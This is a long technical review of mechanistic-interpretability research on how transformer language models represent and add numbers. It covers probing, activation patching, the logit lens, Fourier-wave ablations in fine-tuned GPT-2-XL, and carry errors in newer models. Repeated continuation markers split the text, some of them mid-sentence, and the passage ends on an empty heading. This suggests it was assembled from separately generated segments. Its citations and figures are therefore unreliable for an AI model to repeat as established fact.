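Some of the negative values are too large to be random variation. For GPT-2-XL and modulus 7, a kappa of −12.8% means that the probe was right 3.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for random guessing. A likely reason is that the numbers most similar to a given number, such as 107, 118 and 208 for 108, leave a different remainder when divided by 7. A probe that classifies an unseen number by its similarity to others will then be wrong more often than a random guess. The same is true for moduli 3 and 9.

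A probe that could read only parity from an embedding would narrow the four remainders modulo 4 to two and pick the right one half the time, for a kappa of 33%. The 300-million-parameter transformer's score of 34.9% for modulus 4 could therefore come almost entirely from parity. The pretrained models' embeddings contain more than parity, with scores from 64.5% in GPT-2 to 98.8% in Llama 3.2 3B.

### Numbers of several tokens

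Larger numbers span two or more tokens, so no single row of the embedding table represents them. For numbers up to 999,999, Fu and colleagues probed the vector at the last token in a middle layer. In seven models, kappa for the last digit was between 98% and 100%. This is a modest result, because the last token always includes the last digit. The remainder modulo 1,000 is a better test when the last token has fewer than three digits, because the model then needs information from earlier tokens. Kappa for modulus 1,000 was 99.0% in GPT-2-XL and 92.1% in Llama 3 8B. For modulus 7, all seven models were at chance.

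*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* reports a more direct test of whether information about a number's earlier tokens reaches its last token. In news text, the paper's sinusoidal probe read the second-to-last token of a number from the last token's representation in Llama 3.2 1B with 99% accuracy. For numbers of more than three tokens, accuracy fell quickly, and the fifth token back was almost unreadable. TunedLens, a general-purpose method that translates a middle-layer vector into scores for the whole vocabulary, recovered earlier tokens with at most about 50% accuracy, and none more than two tokens back. The TunedLens results alone would have suggested that the model loses most of the number.

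### Readable does not mean used

A successful probe shows that a vector contains some information, but the model's later layers may never use it. In their addition questions, Zhu and colleagues could read the value of the first number at every later position, including at the words after it. They then used activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another. Patching the vectors at those words had almost no effect on the answer, so the model seems not to use the copies of the number there to compute the sum.

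For 5678 + 1234 in Mistral 7B, Zhu and colleagues replaced the vector at the token "8" with one from a run in which the first number was 9999. The model then answered 6913, the correct sum for 5679 + 1234. It had used only the last digit from that position, although a probe can read the full value 9999 from the new vector.

A probe may also do some of the calculation itself. In one division test in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, the model answered 5.9% of the questions correctly. For 94.4% of its wrong answers, a probe on at least one layer could produce the right result. Probe accuracy doesn't show whether the model computed the answer and failed to output it, or the probe calculated it from traces of the two inputs.

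Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing what the probe reads and observing the model's output. Zhu and colleagues pushed Mistral's vectors along the direction for a larger answer, and the answer increased in up to 73% of cases. But they counted any increase as a success, and in one example the sum went from 6455 to 12515. The experiment shows that the size code can influence the answer, but it doesn't show that the code can control the answer exactly.

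Levy and Geva tried to change a specific digit by making a half turn on its decimal circle, which adds 5 modulo 10. Turning the tens digit of 375, for example, should give 325. They made this change in layer 3 of Llama 3 8B while the model completed prompts such as "375 + 0 =". The model output the intended number in 15% of cases for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units, and about half of the outputs came close. A comparable change to the size code worked less than 1% of the time. The digit circles matter, but most attempts failed, and Levy and Geva suggest that the model has secondary codes or had already passed some information on before the change. The redundancy of periods 2, 5 and 10 could also contribute. Turning 108 into 103 changes its parity, but a half turn on the period-10 circle alone would leave a period-2 wave that still marks the number as even.

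Kadlčík and colleagues found four numbers that their probe misread in Llama 3 1B. They adjusted the embeddings of those numbers until the probe read them correctly, and the model's error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. This suggests that the model uses the same pattern as the probe, though four numbers are a very small sample.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) likewise note that the features probes find do not always affect a model's output. They therefore used their Fourier probes to set the waves in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B to those of a different sum. This moved the model's answers towards the new sum, but they had to make the waves ten times as strong as normal. This suggests to them that the waves alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.

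## What each layer of GPT-2-XL contributes to a sum

Every attention and MLP layer contributes to the score of each possible answer. Zhou and colleagues examined these contributions in GPT-2-XL to find which numbers each layer makes more likely. The model's own output matrix, W, converts a layer's output into scores, so they needed no probe.

### Training the model to add

Zhou and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on sums of two numbers from 0 to 260, so that every answer is a single token. Each question has one of five phrasings, such as "Total of 15 and 93." or "What is the sum of 15 and 93?" After 50 passes through 27,400 training questions, the model answered 99.74% of 3,420 test questions correctly.

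That accuracy would mean less if the same sums had appeared in training. An appendix to the preprint describes "various phrasings" for each pair of numbers, so one phrasing could have been in the training set and another in the test set. The published version corrects this to a single phrasing per pair. The dataset's size is consistent with the correction, since it has about 34,240 questions and there are 34,191 pairs of numbers from 0 to 260 if order doesn't matter. If a test question asked for the sum of 15 and 93, the training set therefore probably didn't include that sum in either order.

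### Reading a prediction from an intermediate layer

To follow the prediction through the network, Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens. This method treats the residual stream after layer l as if it were the final one:

logits(l) = W·h(l)

The method comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by nostalgebraist that examined the same 48-layer model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the method as setting the contributions of all later layers to zero.

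The lens can work because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a partial answer can keep the same form all the way to the output. But *interpreting GPT* points out that a model could instead rotate its vectors at every layer without losing any information, and the lens would then produce nonsense. Belrose and colleagues found that the lens works reasonably well for GPT-2 but poorly for several other models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers.

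In the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, the lens rarely gives the exact answer between layers 20 and 30, but its prediction is often within 10 of it. A random guess from 0 to 520 would come that close to an answer such as 108 only 4% of the time. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model computes the sum in stages. They argue that a memorised answer should appear at one particular layer, as earlier work had found a single MLP layer that maps a country to its capital.

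The gradual approach to the answer is evidence against a single lookup. It is weaker evidence about when the model computes the exact sum, because the lens detects an answer only once it is in a form that W can decode. In one example from *interpreting GPT*, GPT-2 has to repeat the word "plasma" from earlier in the text. The word becomes the top prediction only in the very last layers, although the model must have kept some record of it until then.

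Later studies found the same delay in addition. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) tested sums of two three-digit numbers. Probes could recover the sum from about layer 17 or 18, but the correct token first ranked highest under the lens in layers 23 to 31, most often in layer 28. For sums of three or four numbers, *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports probe accuracy above 80% from about layer 24, while the lens recovered little before layer 30. GPT-2-XL may likewise hold a more exact answer between layers 20 and 30 than the lens shows.

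### The scores from a single layer

The lens shows the running total. To isolate one layer's contribution, Zhou and colleagues multiply W by that layer's output alone and apply the Fourier transform to the resulting 521 scores. They ignore the constant term because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the prediction.

This calculation omits the normalisation that GPT-2 applies to the residual stream before multiplying it by W. Normalisation includes dividing the stream by a measure of its overall size, which depends on all the layers together. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) handles a similar step in another model by fixing the divisor at its value in the complete run, so that the layers' contributions add up exactly.

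For 15 + 93, Zhou and colleagues found clear patterns in individual layers:

| Layer | Strongest fast waves | Numbers whose scores it raises |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layer 33 | Period 2 | Even numbers |
| Attention layer 40 | Periods 5 and 10 | Numbers with the same remainder as 108 modulo 5 and 10 |

MLP layer 45 also separates numbers by their remainder modulo 10. Most MLP layers raise the scores of numbers near the answer, 108, whatever their last digit. Zhou and colleagues call this approximation, and they call it classification when a layer raises the scores of all numbers that share the answer's remainder. The same layer can do both. Nearly all the attention layers show the periodic pattern of classification.

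One prompt can't show that layer 33 tracks the parity of the answer, because 108 is even and the layer might raise the logits of even numbers on every prompt. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the whole test set and averaged the spectra of the last 15 layers. The spectra of both attention and MLP layers have spikes at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, but only those of the MLP layers have strong low-frequency components. The same spikes appeared when the questions were written in reverse Polish notation, as in "15,93+".

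The averages are not conclusive, because a spectrum shows how strong a wave is but not where it peaks. Some of these spikes would also probably appear whatever the layers compute. GPT-2 uses the same table for its embeddings and its output matrix, as *interpreting GPT* explains. The columns of that table contain waves of periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, so multiplying W by an arbitrary vector would tend to produce scores with the same periods.

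The differences between layers are harder to explain in this way. The same matrix W gives mainly period 2 for one layer and periods 5 and 10 for another, and it gives strong slow waves for MLP layers but not for attention layers. Other evidence suggests that the peaks follow the answer. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the period-2 wave in the layers' outputs, the model's predictions had the right parity 99.59% of the time, while a fixed preference for even numbers would have been right only about half the time. This result is for all the layers together, so it doesn't establish what layer 33 does by itself.

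### How a few waves pick out 108

For 15 + 93, Zhou and colleagues added the five strongest waves in the final logits. The total is highest at 108, so these five waves are enough to identify the answer in this example.

A toy sum shows how waves that each fit many numbers can single out one. Take four cosines of equal height, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 104, and give each of them a peak at 108. With m = n − 108, the score of n is

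cos(2πm/2) + cos(2πm/5) + cos(2πm/10) + cos(2πm/104)

| Number | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 104 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 98, 118 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 3.82 |
| 107, 109 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 106, 110 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 103, 113 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 318, 418 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 3.99 |

This is only an illustration, since the waves in GPT-2-XL have different heights and don't necessarily all peak at 108. But it shows that the fast waves lower the scores of 107 and 109, while the slow wave lowers the scores of 98 and 118.

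The last row shows why one slow wave is not enough. The numbers 318 and 418 differ from 108 by 210 and 310, which are nearly multiples of the wave's period of 104, so the wave is almost back at its peak for both. A fifth cosine, with period 520, fixes this by lowering the sum to 3.17 for 318 and 418, compared with 5.00 for 108 and 4.82 for 98 and 118.

A network can place the peaks with an identity from trigonometry. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes this step in a transformer trained on modular multiplication. Suppose the residual stream contains the cosine and sine for the answer s, and the part of the output matrix for each candidate n contains the cosine and sine for n. Multiplying the two gives

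cos(2πs/T)·cos(2πn/T) + sin(2πs/T)·sin(2πn/T) = cos(2π(n − s)/T)

which is a wave over the candidates with its peak at s. GPT-2-XL has suitable waves in its output matrix, so it could use the same step. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes that Feucht and colleagues trained do find the required cosines and sines of the sum in the residual stream, for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, from about layer 15.

### Why a slow wave can miss the answer

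The slow waves in GPT-2-XL often peak slightly to one side of the answer. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the model not learning the exact ratio of cosine to sine, which determines the phase. Placing a wave of period 520 exactly means choosing among 520 positions, compared with two for a wave of period 2.

The same phase error also shifts the peak further when the period is long. To put a peak within 0.5 of 108, the model must set the phase to within 18° at period 10, but to within about 0.35° at period 520.

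The slow waves don't have to be so precise. Suppose both slow waves in the toy sum peak at 112 instead of 108. Then 108 is 4 away from the peak and 118 is 6 away, so 108 still has the higher score. The answer changes only if the peak moves past 113, in which case it increases by 10, to 118.

The last digit stays correct wherever the slow waves peak. The three fast waves add up to 3 at numbers ending in 8 and to at most 0.5 at all others, a difference of at least 2.5. Every number in the range is within eight steps of one ending in 8, and over eight steps the two slow waves together change by less than 0.6, which is far too little to offset that difference.

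Zhou and colleagues also tested the model with only the period-520 wave. It got more than 96% of answers wrong, but its predictions were roughly normally distributed around the correct ones, as expected from approximation without classification. The errors after filtering out fast or slow waves separately also fit this split between approximation and classification.

### The multiplication test

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of GPT-2-XL on multiplication to check whether the periodic pattern is specific to addition. They allowed products up to 10,000, because a limit of 520 would have left too few questions. This copy answered only 74.58% of the held-out validation questions correctly. Its layer outputs again had sparse spectra, with spikes at periods of about 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10.

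A last-digit code is also useful for multiplication, because the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of its factors. In 15 × 93, the last digits 5 and 3 multiply to 15, so the product, 1,395, must end in 5. But adding the angles for 5 and 3, as one would for a sum, would give 8 instead.

The test gives little evidence of how the model finds the product. Most of the products are larger than 520 and usually need more than one token, so the scores for single tokens from 0 to 520 can cover only part of the answer. Some of the periodicity could again come from the output matrix. The spectra show that periodic outputs also occur outside addition, but they don't show that the model uses them to multiply.

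### Direct and indirect contributions

These readings all measure a layer's direct contribution, the amount its output adds to the scores if no later layer responds to it. A layer can also contribute indirectly by supplying information that later layers transform. For example, an attention layer that brings 15 and 93 to the last token is essential to the sum, but its output may not raise the score of 108 because the model may not have added the numbers yet. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) warns that multiplying such a component's output directly by W captures only a side effect and can suggest an illusory interpretation.

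McGrath and colleagues measured how much this matters in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. For each layer, they compared its direct contribution to the top token's score with how far that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with one from a different prompt. For most layers and prompts, the score fell by less than the direct contribution. It should have fallen by at least that much, because later layers also lose the input they would have received from that layer.

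When McGrath and colleagues disabled one attention layer in a language model, other layers partly compensated. A later attention layer increased its contribution, and MLP layers that had been lowering the top token's score lowered it by less. If GPT-2-XL compensates in the same way during addition, it could still add correctly without a layer whose output has a strong period-10 wave.

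## Removing frequencies from GPT-2-XL

Zhou and colleagues tested which waves GPT-2-XL needs for addition, since the spectra of its layers' outputs show only which waves it produces. In this ablation, they removed bands of frequencies from the running model and recorded how its answers changed.

### How the filter works

The filter acts on the output of an attention or MLP layer before the model adds it to the residual stream. If x is that output, a vector of 1,600 values, the filter replaces it with the vector y that solves

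minimise ‖x − y‖² subject to B F W y = 0

W is the output matrix, cut down to the 521 rows for the numbers 0 to 520, so Wy contains the scores that y adds to those numbers. F is a 521 × 521 matrix with one wave in each row. Its first row is constant, and a sine and a cosine follow for each component k from 1 to 260:

√(2/520)·sin(2πkn/520) and √(2/520)·cos(2πkn/520), for n = 0, …, 520

Multiplying the scores by F gives the strength of every wave in them. B is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each wave to remove and a 0 for each wave to ignore, and it always has a 0 for the constant row of F. The condition BFWy = 0 means that y adds none of the unwanted waves to the number scores.

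Each row of the product FW is a direction in the 1,600-dimensional space of layer outputs. If r is the row for one wave, r·x is the amount of that wave in the scores that x produces. To remove a single wave, the filter subtracts the part of x that lies along r:

y = x − (r·x / r·r) r

To remove a whole band, the filter subtracts the part of x that lies in the space spanned by the band's rows. This projects x onto the null space of BFW, which is the set of all vectors v for which BFWv = 0.

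This removes the unwanted waves completely, but it can also change the strength of the other waves, because the directions for two waves need not be perpendicular. Suppose a slow wave has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a fast wave has the direction (1, 0). A layer output of (0.6, 0.8) contains the slow wave with a strength of 1. Removing the fast wave leaves (0, 0.8), and the strength of the slow wave falls to 0.64. Zhou and colleagues don't report how much their filter changes the waves it is meant to keep.

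They put the boundary between the bands at component 50, which has a period of 10.4. The slow waves, components 1 to 49, take up 98 rows of F, and the fast waves, components 50 to 260, take up 422. One of those 422 rows contains only zeros, because the sine of period 2 is zero at every whole number. If the remaining rows stay independent after multiplication by W, removing the slow waves removes 98 of a layer's 1,600 dimensions (6%), and removing the fast waves removes 421 (26%).

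### Accuracy after filtering

Zhou and colleagues applied the filter to all the attention layers, all the MLP layers, or both, and retested the fine-tuned model on the same questions. The loss in this table is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability.

| Waves removed | Layers filtered | Loss | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.0073 | 99.74% |
| Slow | Attention and MLP | 4.0842 | 5.94% |
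| Slow | Attention only | 0.0352 | 99.12% |
| Slow | MLP only | 2.1399 | 35.89% |
| Fast | Attention and MLP | 1.8598 | 27.08% |
| Fast | Attention only | 0.5943 | 78.36% |
| Fast | MLP only | 0.1213 | 98.10% |

The model needs both bands. It depends much more on slow waves from the MLP layers than on slow waves from the attention layers, and the reverse is true of fast waves. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLP layers mainly approximate the answer, while attention layers mainly classify it by its remainder. One sentence in the preprint swaps the two bands by mistake and attributes approximation to the fast waves. The published version corrects this, and the table is the same in both versions.

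They also write that removing slow waves from attention layers, or fast waves from MLP layers, "does not impact performance". This is a little too strong. The unmodified model's accuracy is 99.74%, or 9 wrong answers on 3,420 test questions. It gets about 30 wrong without the attention layers' slow waves and about 65 wrong without the MLP layers' fast waves. The loss increases by factors of about 5 and 17, respectively.

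### Why the errors have different sizes

The model's wrong answers are more informative than its accuracy. After Zhou and colleagues removed the slow waves from the MLP layers, the answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 and 100, but the last digit was still correct. After they removed the fast waves from the attention layers, every error was smaller than 6.

The toy sum of cosines for 15 + 93 = 108, with periods 2, 5, 10, 104 and 520, reproduces both patterns. Without the two slow waves, of periods 104 and 520, the sum is equally high at all 52 numbers ending in 8 from 8 to 518, and at least 2.5 lower at every other number. Any small remaining contribution can break the tie in favour of 98 or 208, but it would have to exceed 2.5 to change the last digit. In GPT-2-XL, the attention layers still supply some slow waves in this condition, which may be why the model gets 35.89% of the answers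 right.

A tie among numbers with the same last digit explains why the errors are multiples of 10, but not why 50 and 100 would stand out among them. That may be because some of the remaining waves repeat every 50 or 100 numbers. A wave of period 100, for example, has the same value at 108 and 208, so it can't help the model tell them apart.

Without the three fast waves, the toy sum still peaks at 108, but the total there is 2, compared with about 1.998 at 107 and 109, so a slight shift in the slow waves changes the answer.

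The toy sum also explains why the errors stay below 6. With all five waves, the prediction is right only if the slow waves peak within about 5 of the answer. The unfiltered GPT-2-XL is almost always right. If it works in the same way, its slow waves must almost always peak within about 5 of the answer, and removing the fast waves then leaves an error of at most about 5.

The errors that are multiples of 10 are stronger evidence than the errors smaller than 6. With the MLP layers' slow waves removed, the model got about 2,190 test questions wrong, and according to Zhou and colleagues, every wrong answer was off by a multiple of 10. General damage to the model would be unlikely to leave the last digit correct so consistently. It could, however, produce errors smaller than 6, because any mild disturbance of a code for size leads to near misses.

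### Keeping a single wave

In another test, Zhou and colleagues removed every wave except one from the outputs of all the layers. They changed B to have a 0 for the constant and the wave they kept, and a 1 for everything else.

With only the wave of period 2, the layers give all even numbers one score and all odd numbers another, so the test can check only the parity of the answer. The model still gets parity right 99.59% of the time, even though the filter removes about 518 of the 1,600 dimensions from every layer's output. This accuracy shows that the model can compute the phase of this wave without adding any other wave to the number scores.

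With only the wave of period 520, the model's predictions were roughly normally distributed around the correct answers, and about 3.5% were exactly right. A normal distribution with that share of exact answers has a standard deviation of about 11, which corresponds to a phase error of about 8° at this period.

An error of that size is too large for the fast waves to correct reliably. The peak of such a distribution would be within 5 of the answer only about a third of the time, and otherwise the fast waves would select a number off by 10 or more. The full model's 99.74% accuracy therefore suggests that it relies on other slow waves besides the period-520 wave. This comparison is rough because removing the other waves also changes the input to later layers, which could itself make the phase less accurate.

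### How strict is the division of labour?

If attention layers classified and MLP layers approximated, filtering both kinds of layer should cost about as much as the two separate losses combined. In fact it costs much more. These are the losses of accuracy in percentage points:

| Waves removed | Attention only | MLP only | Sum of the two | Both filtered together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 21.4 | 1.6 | 23.0 | 72.7 |
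| Slow | 0.6 | 63.9 | 64.5 | 93.8 |

Removing the fast waves from the MLP layers lowers accuracy by 1.6 points if the attention layers are intact, but by 51.3 points if the attention layers' fast waves have already been removed. The MLP layers must therefore also classify, and their fast waves can often determine the last digit without those of the attention layers. Likewise, removing the attention layers' slow waves lowers accuracy by 0.6 points if the MLP layers are intact, but by 30 points if the MLP layers' slow waves have already been removed. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues write that approximation is performed primarily by the MLP layers "alone". In the published version, they drop that word and add that the attention layers contribute.

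The toy sum shows how such a pattern can arise without any layer changing its behaviour. Suppose both slow waves peak at 112, so only the fast waves keep the answer at 108. Even if the fast waves shrink to 2% of their normal height, 108 scores 2.03 and 112 scores 2.01, so the answer is still correct. It changes only when the fast waves almost disappear. If both kinds of layer supplied half of each fast wave, the answer would stay correct after removing either half and become wrong only after removing both.

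Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much each kind of layer contributes to a wave. The loss of 1.6 points shows that the model rarely needs the MLP layers' part of the fast waves while the attention layers supply the rest, not that this part is small. The averaged spectra are consistent with this, since the outputs of both kinds of layer have the fast spikes.

### What counts as a slow wave

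Zhou and colleagues justify the split into two bands with the single-wave tests, in which the model handled period 2 well and period 520 badly. These tests compare only the two ends of the spectrum, so they do not show where the boundary should be. The cut is at period 10.4, with longer periods in the slow band, so the wave of period 10 is only two components inside the fast band.

Many of those longer periods can help encode digits. The tens digit repeats every 100 numbers, so waves of period 100, 50 and 20 help to encode it, and all three are in the slow band. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe number representations as including a circle of period 100 and a separate linear component for size. Removing the slow band from GPT-2-XL would destroy information about both digits and size.

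The errors after this removal fit either a size code or a periodic code. Losing a sense of size or losing the tens and hundreds digits would leave the last digit right and the rest wrong. If errors of 50 and 100 are more common than errors of 20 or 30, a periodic code would fit better, since noise in a size code should produce large errors less often than small ones. Removing the waves with periods near 100 and 50 separately from the slowest ones would help to distinguish the two explanations, but Zhou and colleagues tested the slow band only as a whole.

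The waves in the slow band can combine into a peak narrow enough to locate a number to within a few steps. If all 49 waves had equal height and peaked at 108, their sum would be 6% lower at 107 and 109 than at 108, and it would fall to 4% of its maximum at 103 and 113. This may partly explain why GPT-2-XL still got 27.08% of answers exactly right without any fast waves from its layers, compared with about 3.5% when it had only the wave of period 520. If its errors without the fast waves were normally distributed, a success rate of 27% would mean a standard deviation of about 1.4.

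The exact boundary is also uncertain. Each component has two rows in F, so component 50 starts near row 100. The main text and one definition in the appendix place the cut there, but the formal definition of the filter places it at row 50. That would put the boundary at component 25, with a period of 20.8, and the fast filter would remove about 470 dimensions. The formal definition is probably a mistake, although the published version repeats it. The spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 are in the fast band under either definition.

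### The missing comparison with random directions

Removing many directions from a model's vectors can damage its performance regardless of what those directions encode. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced a control for this in *Amnesic Probing*. They removed grammatical information from the vectors that Google's language model BERT uses to predict words, then compared the damage with the damage from removing the same number of random directions.

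The damage from removing random directions depended strongly on how many were removed. BERT's vectors have 768 coordinates, and its accuracy at predicting words was 94.12% with none removed. Removing 264 random directions reduced its accuracy to 89.65%, removing 585 reduced it to 56.47%, and removing 738 reduced it to 12.31%.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated part of that study in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. In two of three cases, random removal lowered accuracy more than targeted removal did, so the drop in accuracy was not evidence that BERT used the grammatical information. They then used more precise methods that removed at most 45 directions. With these methods, random removal lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, while targeted removal lowered it by between 4 and 29 points.

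Zhou and colleagues report no such control and did not release their code. The slow filter removes a similar proportion of dimensions to the precise methods, and the fast filter removes a proportion in the range where random removal did modest harm to BERT. But the comparison is loose, because Elazar and colleagues changed BERT's vectors only once, just before the prediction, whereas Zhou and colleagues filtered the outputs of up to 96 attention and MLP layers.

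The paper's results show that the number of dimensions removed can't fully explain the drop in accuracy. Removing 421 dimensions from the MLP layers' outputs lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, while removing 98 from the same outputs lowered it by 63.9. The single-wave test also supports this, since the model kept the right parity after losing even more dimensions. However, getting parity right is easier than getting an exact sum, which requires the model to place several waves correctly at once.

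A random control would be most useful for the fast waves of the attention layers, because the loss of 21.4 points is moderate, the filter removes over a quarter of the dimensions, and mild general damage might produce near misses. The same filter does little harm to the MLP layers, which is evidence against general damage but does not rule it out, because attention outputs may be more sensitive to any change. The control should match the removed part in length as well as in number of dimensions. Removing 421 random directions would remove on average 26% of a vector's squared length, but removing the directions in W that produce fast waves could remove much more or much less.

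Elazar and colleagues also tested whether putting the removed information back would restore accuracy. They gave the model the correct grammatical labels and retrained its last step, which in most cases returned accuracy to or near its original level. The equivalent test for GPT-2-XL would be to add waves with the correct remainder back to the filtered vectors and check whether the model gets the last digit right again.

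Ablation methods also differ in what they substitute for the removed part. Zhou and colleagues keep the constant term over the candidate answers, but they set each unwanted wave to zero rather than to its average over many questions. If a layer always slightly raises the scores of even numbers, for example, the filter removes that fixed increase along with the part that depends on the sum, so later layers receive unusual input.

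*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes tests that keep the mean of the MLP activations in models trained on modular arithmetic. Retaining only this mean and five chosen Fourier components preserved the models' solution, while removing those five components reduced accuracy by 98.7 to 99.6 percentage points. Together, the tests show that the components are both sufficient and necessary for the task. These models learned sums that wrap around, so the result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary addition in GPT-2-XL.

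### Direct effects and effects on later layers

The accuracies in the table combine each layer's direct and indirect effects, because filtering a layer also changes the input to every later layer. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the model needed the removed frequencies in its final scores or in a later layer's calculation. In McGrath and colleagues' experiments on factual statements, ablating an early layer had a large total effect even though the layer contributed almost nothing directly to the scores.

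Later layers can also hide how much a removed component mattered. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this can happen without active repair, because a later component may already have been counteracting the earlier one, and removing the earlier one also ends that counteraction. If some MLP layers in GPT-2-XL normally weaken the waves that attention layers write, filtering the attention layers would remove both the waves and the weakening. The drop to 78.36% would then understate how much the attention layers contribute.

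Normalisation also compensates for the filter, because if the filter makes the residual stream smaller, normalisation makes everything that remains relatively larger. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that normalisation can offset around 30% of the direct effect of ablating an attention head, a unit within an attention layer. Rescaling at the end of the network has little influence on which number scores highest, because it changes all the scores in proportion. But GPT-2 also normalises the input of every layer, where rescaling can affect the calculation itself.

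When both attention and MLP layers are filtered, as in two rows of the table, the model has less room to compensate. If no layer can write fast waves to the number scores, no later layer can replace the missing ones. The drop to 27.08% is therefore better evidence that the model needs fast waves than the result for attention layers alone. But this test also involves the most filtering, so a random control is most needed here.

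Even then, the filter doesn't remove all information about the last digit. It covers only the directions that W turns into fast waves, and a middle layer can store the digit in other directions for later layers to use. The parity test suggests that the model keeps some information this way. Several layers can jointly prepare the phase of the period-2 wave, but the filter prevents them from passing on any other wave in the form that W uses.

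A researcher could measure the direct effect alone by recording every layer's output in a normal run, filtering only their sum, and computing the scores from the result. Every layer would then receive its usual input, so any errors would come from the missing waves in the final scores. Comparing these errors with those in the table would show how much of the damage comes from later layers receiving altered input.

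## Addition in models that were only prompted

The filtering results come from a copy of GPT-2-XL fine-tuned on thousands of sums, so they don't show how a model adds without such training. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested five models without changing their weights. They gave GPT-J and Microsoft's 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 four solved examples before each question, because neither could do the task without examples. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 received only the question.

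### Errors that are multiples of 10

Most of the wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10: 93% for GPT-J, 73% for Phi-2, 87% for PaLM-2, and 100% for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the wrong answers were unrelated to the right ones, the share would be about 10%. GPT-2-XL made the same kind of error when Zhou and colleagues removed the low-frequency Fourier components from its MLP layers, and they suggest that Fourier features play a critical role in the closed models too.

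These figures are weak evidence for waves, because any method that handles the last digit separately produces the same errors. For example, when adding 47 and 38 digit by digit, the units sum to 15, so the last digit is 5 and a 1 carries to the tens. Forgetting the carry gives 75 instead of 85, an error of exactly 10, and a missed carry from the tens to the hundreds gives an error of 100. The last digit is also the easiest in this method because it never depends on a carry. Zhou and colleagues also don't report how many wrong answers each model gave, so the 100% for GPT-4 could be based on only a handful of mistakes.

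A missed carry can only lower the answer, and a carry from the units can only be missed when the last digits add up to 10 or more, which is true of 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for signs of missed carries in GPT-J's answers to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 19.5% of the sums wrong, and more than half of its wrong answers were numbers. Of those, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. When an answer was 10 too low, the last digits were not significantly more likely to add up to 10 or more than for the other errors.

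Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that this falsifies the missed-carry explanation. A non-significant result can't rule out that missed carries caused some of the errors. But GPT-J gave at least 440 answers that were 10 too low, and a sample of that size would have shown it if missed carries had caused most of them. The test doesn't exclude every digit-based method, because a model that encodes the tens digit separately could misread it for reasons unrelated to carrying.

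Kantamneni and Tegmark think the errors arise when GPT-J converts its internal sum into scores for the answers. The strongest wave in the final logits most often has a period of 10, so when the correct answer is 108, 98 and 118 score almost as well. The logits also tend to slope downwards as the candidates get larger, which would explain why answers 10 too low outnumber those 10 too high. They also use the slope to explain why GPT-J makes more mistakes with larger numbers. This explanation is less convincing, because a straight slope gives 98 the same advantage over 108 as it gives 28 over 38.

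### Carry errors in newer models

Carrying does seem to cause many errors in later models. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to add two numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits. Carrying mistakes and misalignment together accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted by a few places, mainly affects long numbers. GPT-5, whose tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits, was noticeably more accurate when the length was a multiple of three.

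The other kind, the close carry error, is more relevant to short sums. The model makes this error when it carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. Answering 39 instead of 29 for 10 + 19 is a close carry error, off by exactly 10. GPT-4's errors in the earlier test could have been of this kind, and the test on GPT-J's answers is not evidence about GPT-4.

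Bie and colleagues found that carrying errors were much more common at column totals of 9 and 10 than at other totals. This suggests that the models estimate whether a carry is due, because a program that followed the school method and sometimes forgot to carry would fail as often at 17 as at 10. *The Shape of Addition* proposes a mechanism for such estimates in Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, when it adds three 10-digit numbers. In 123 + 392 + 136, the last two digits of the three numbers add up to 151, or 1.51 hundreds, so the carry into the hundreds column is 1. *The Shape of Addition* calls the 1.51 the carry potential and argues that the model estimates it with some random error. A small error doesn't change the carry when the potential is 1.51, but it can easily turn 1.98 into 2.01, which makes the hundreds digit 1 too high. The model's errors were concentrated where the carry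 potential was close to a whole number.

This mechanism combines an exact result for each column with an imprecise estimate of size, much like classification and approximation in GPT-2-XL. The resemblance doesn't show that the newer models use waves, because Bie and colleagues had only the models' answers, and a digit-based code could have the same two parts.

### Layer spectra without fine-tuning

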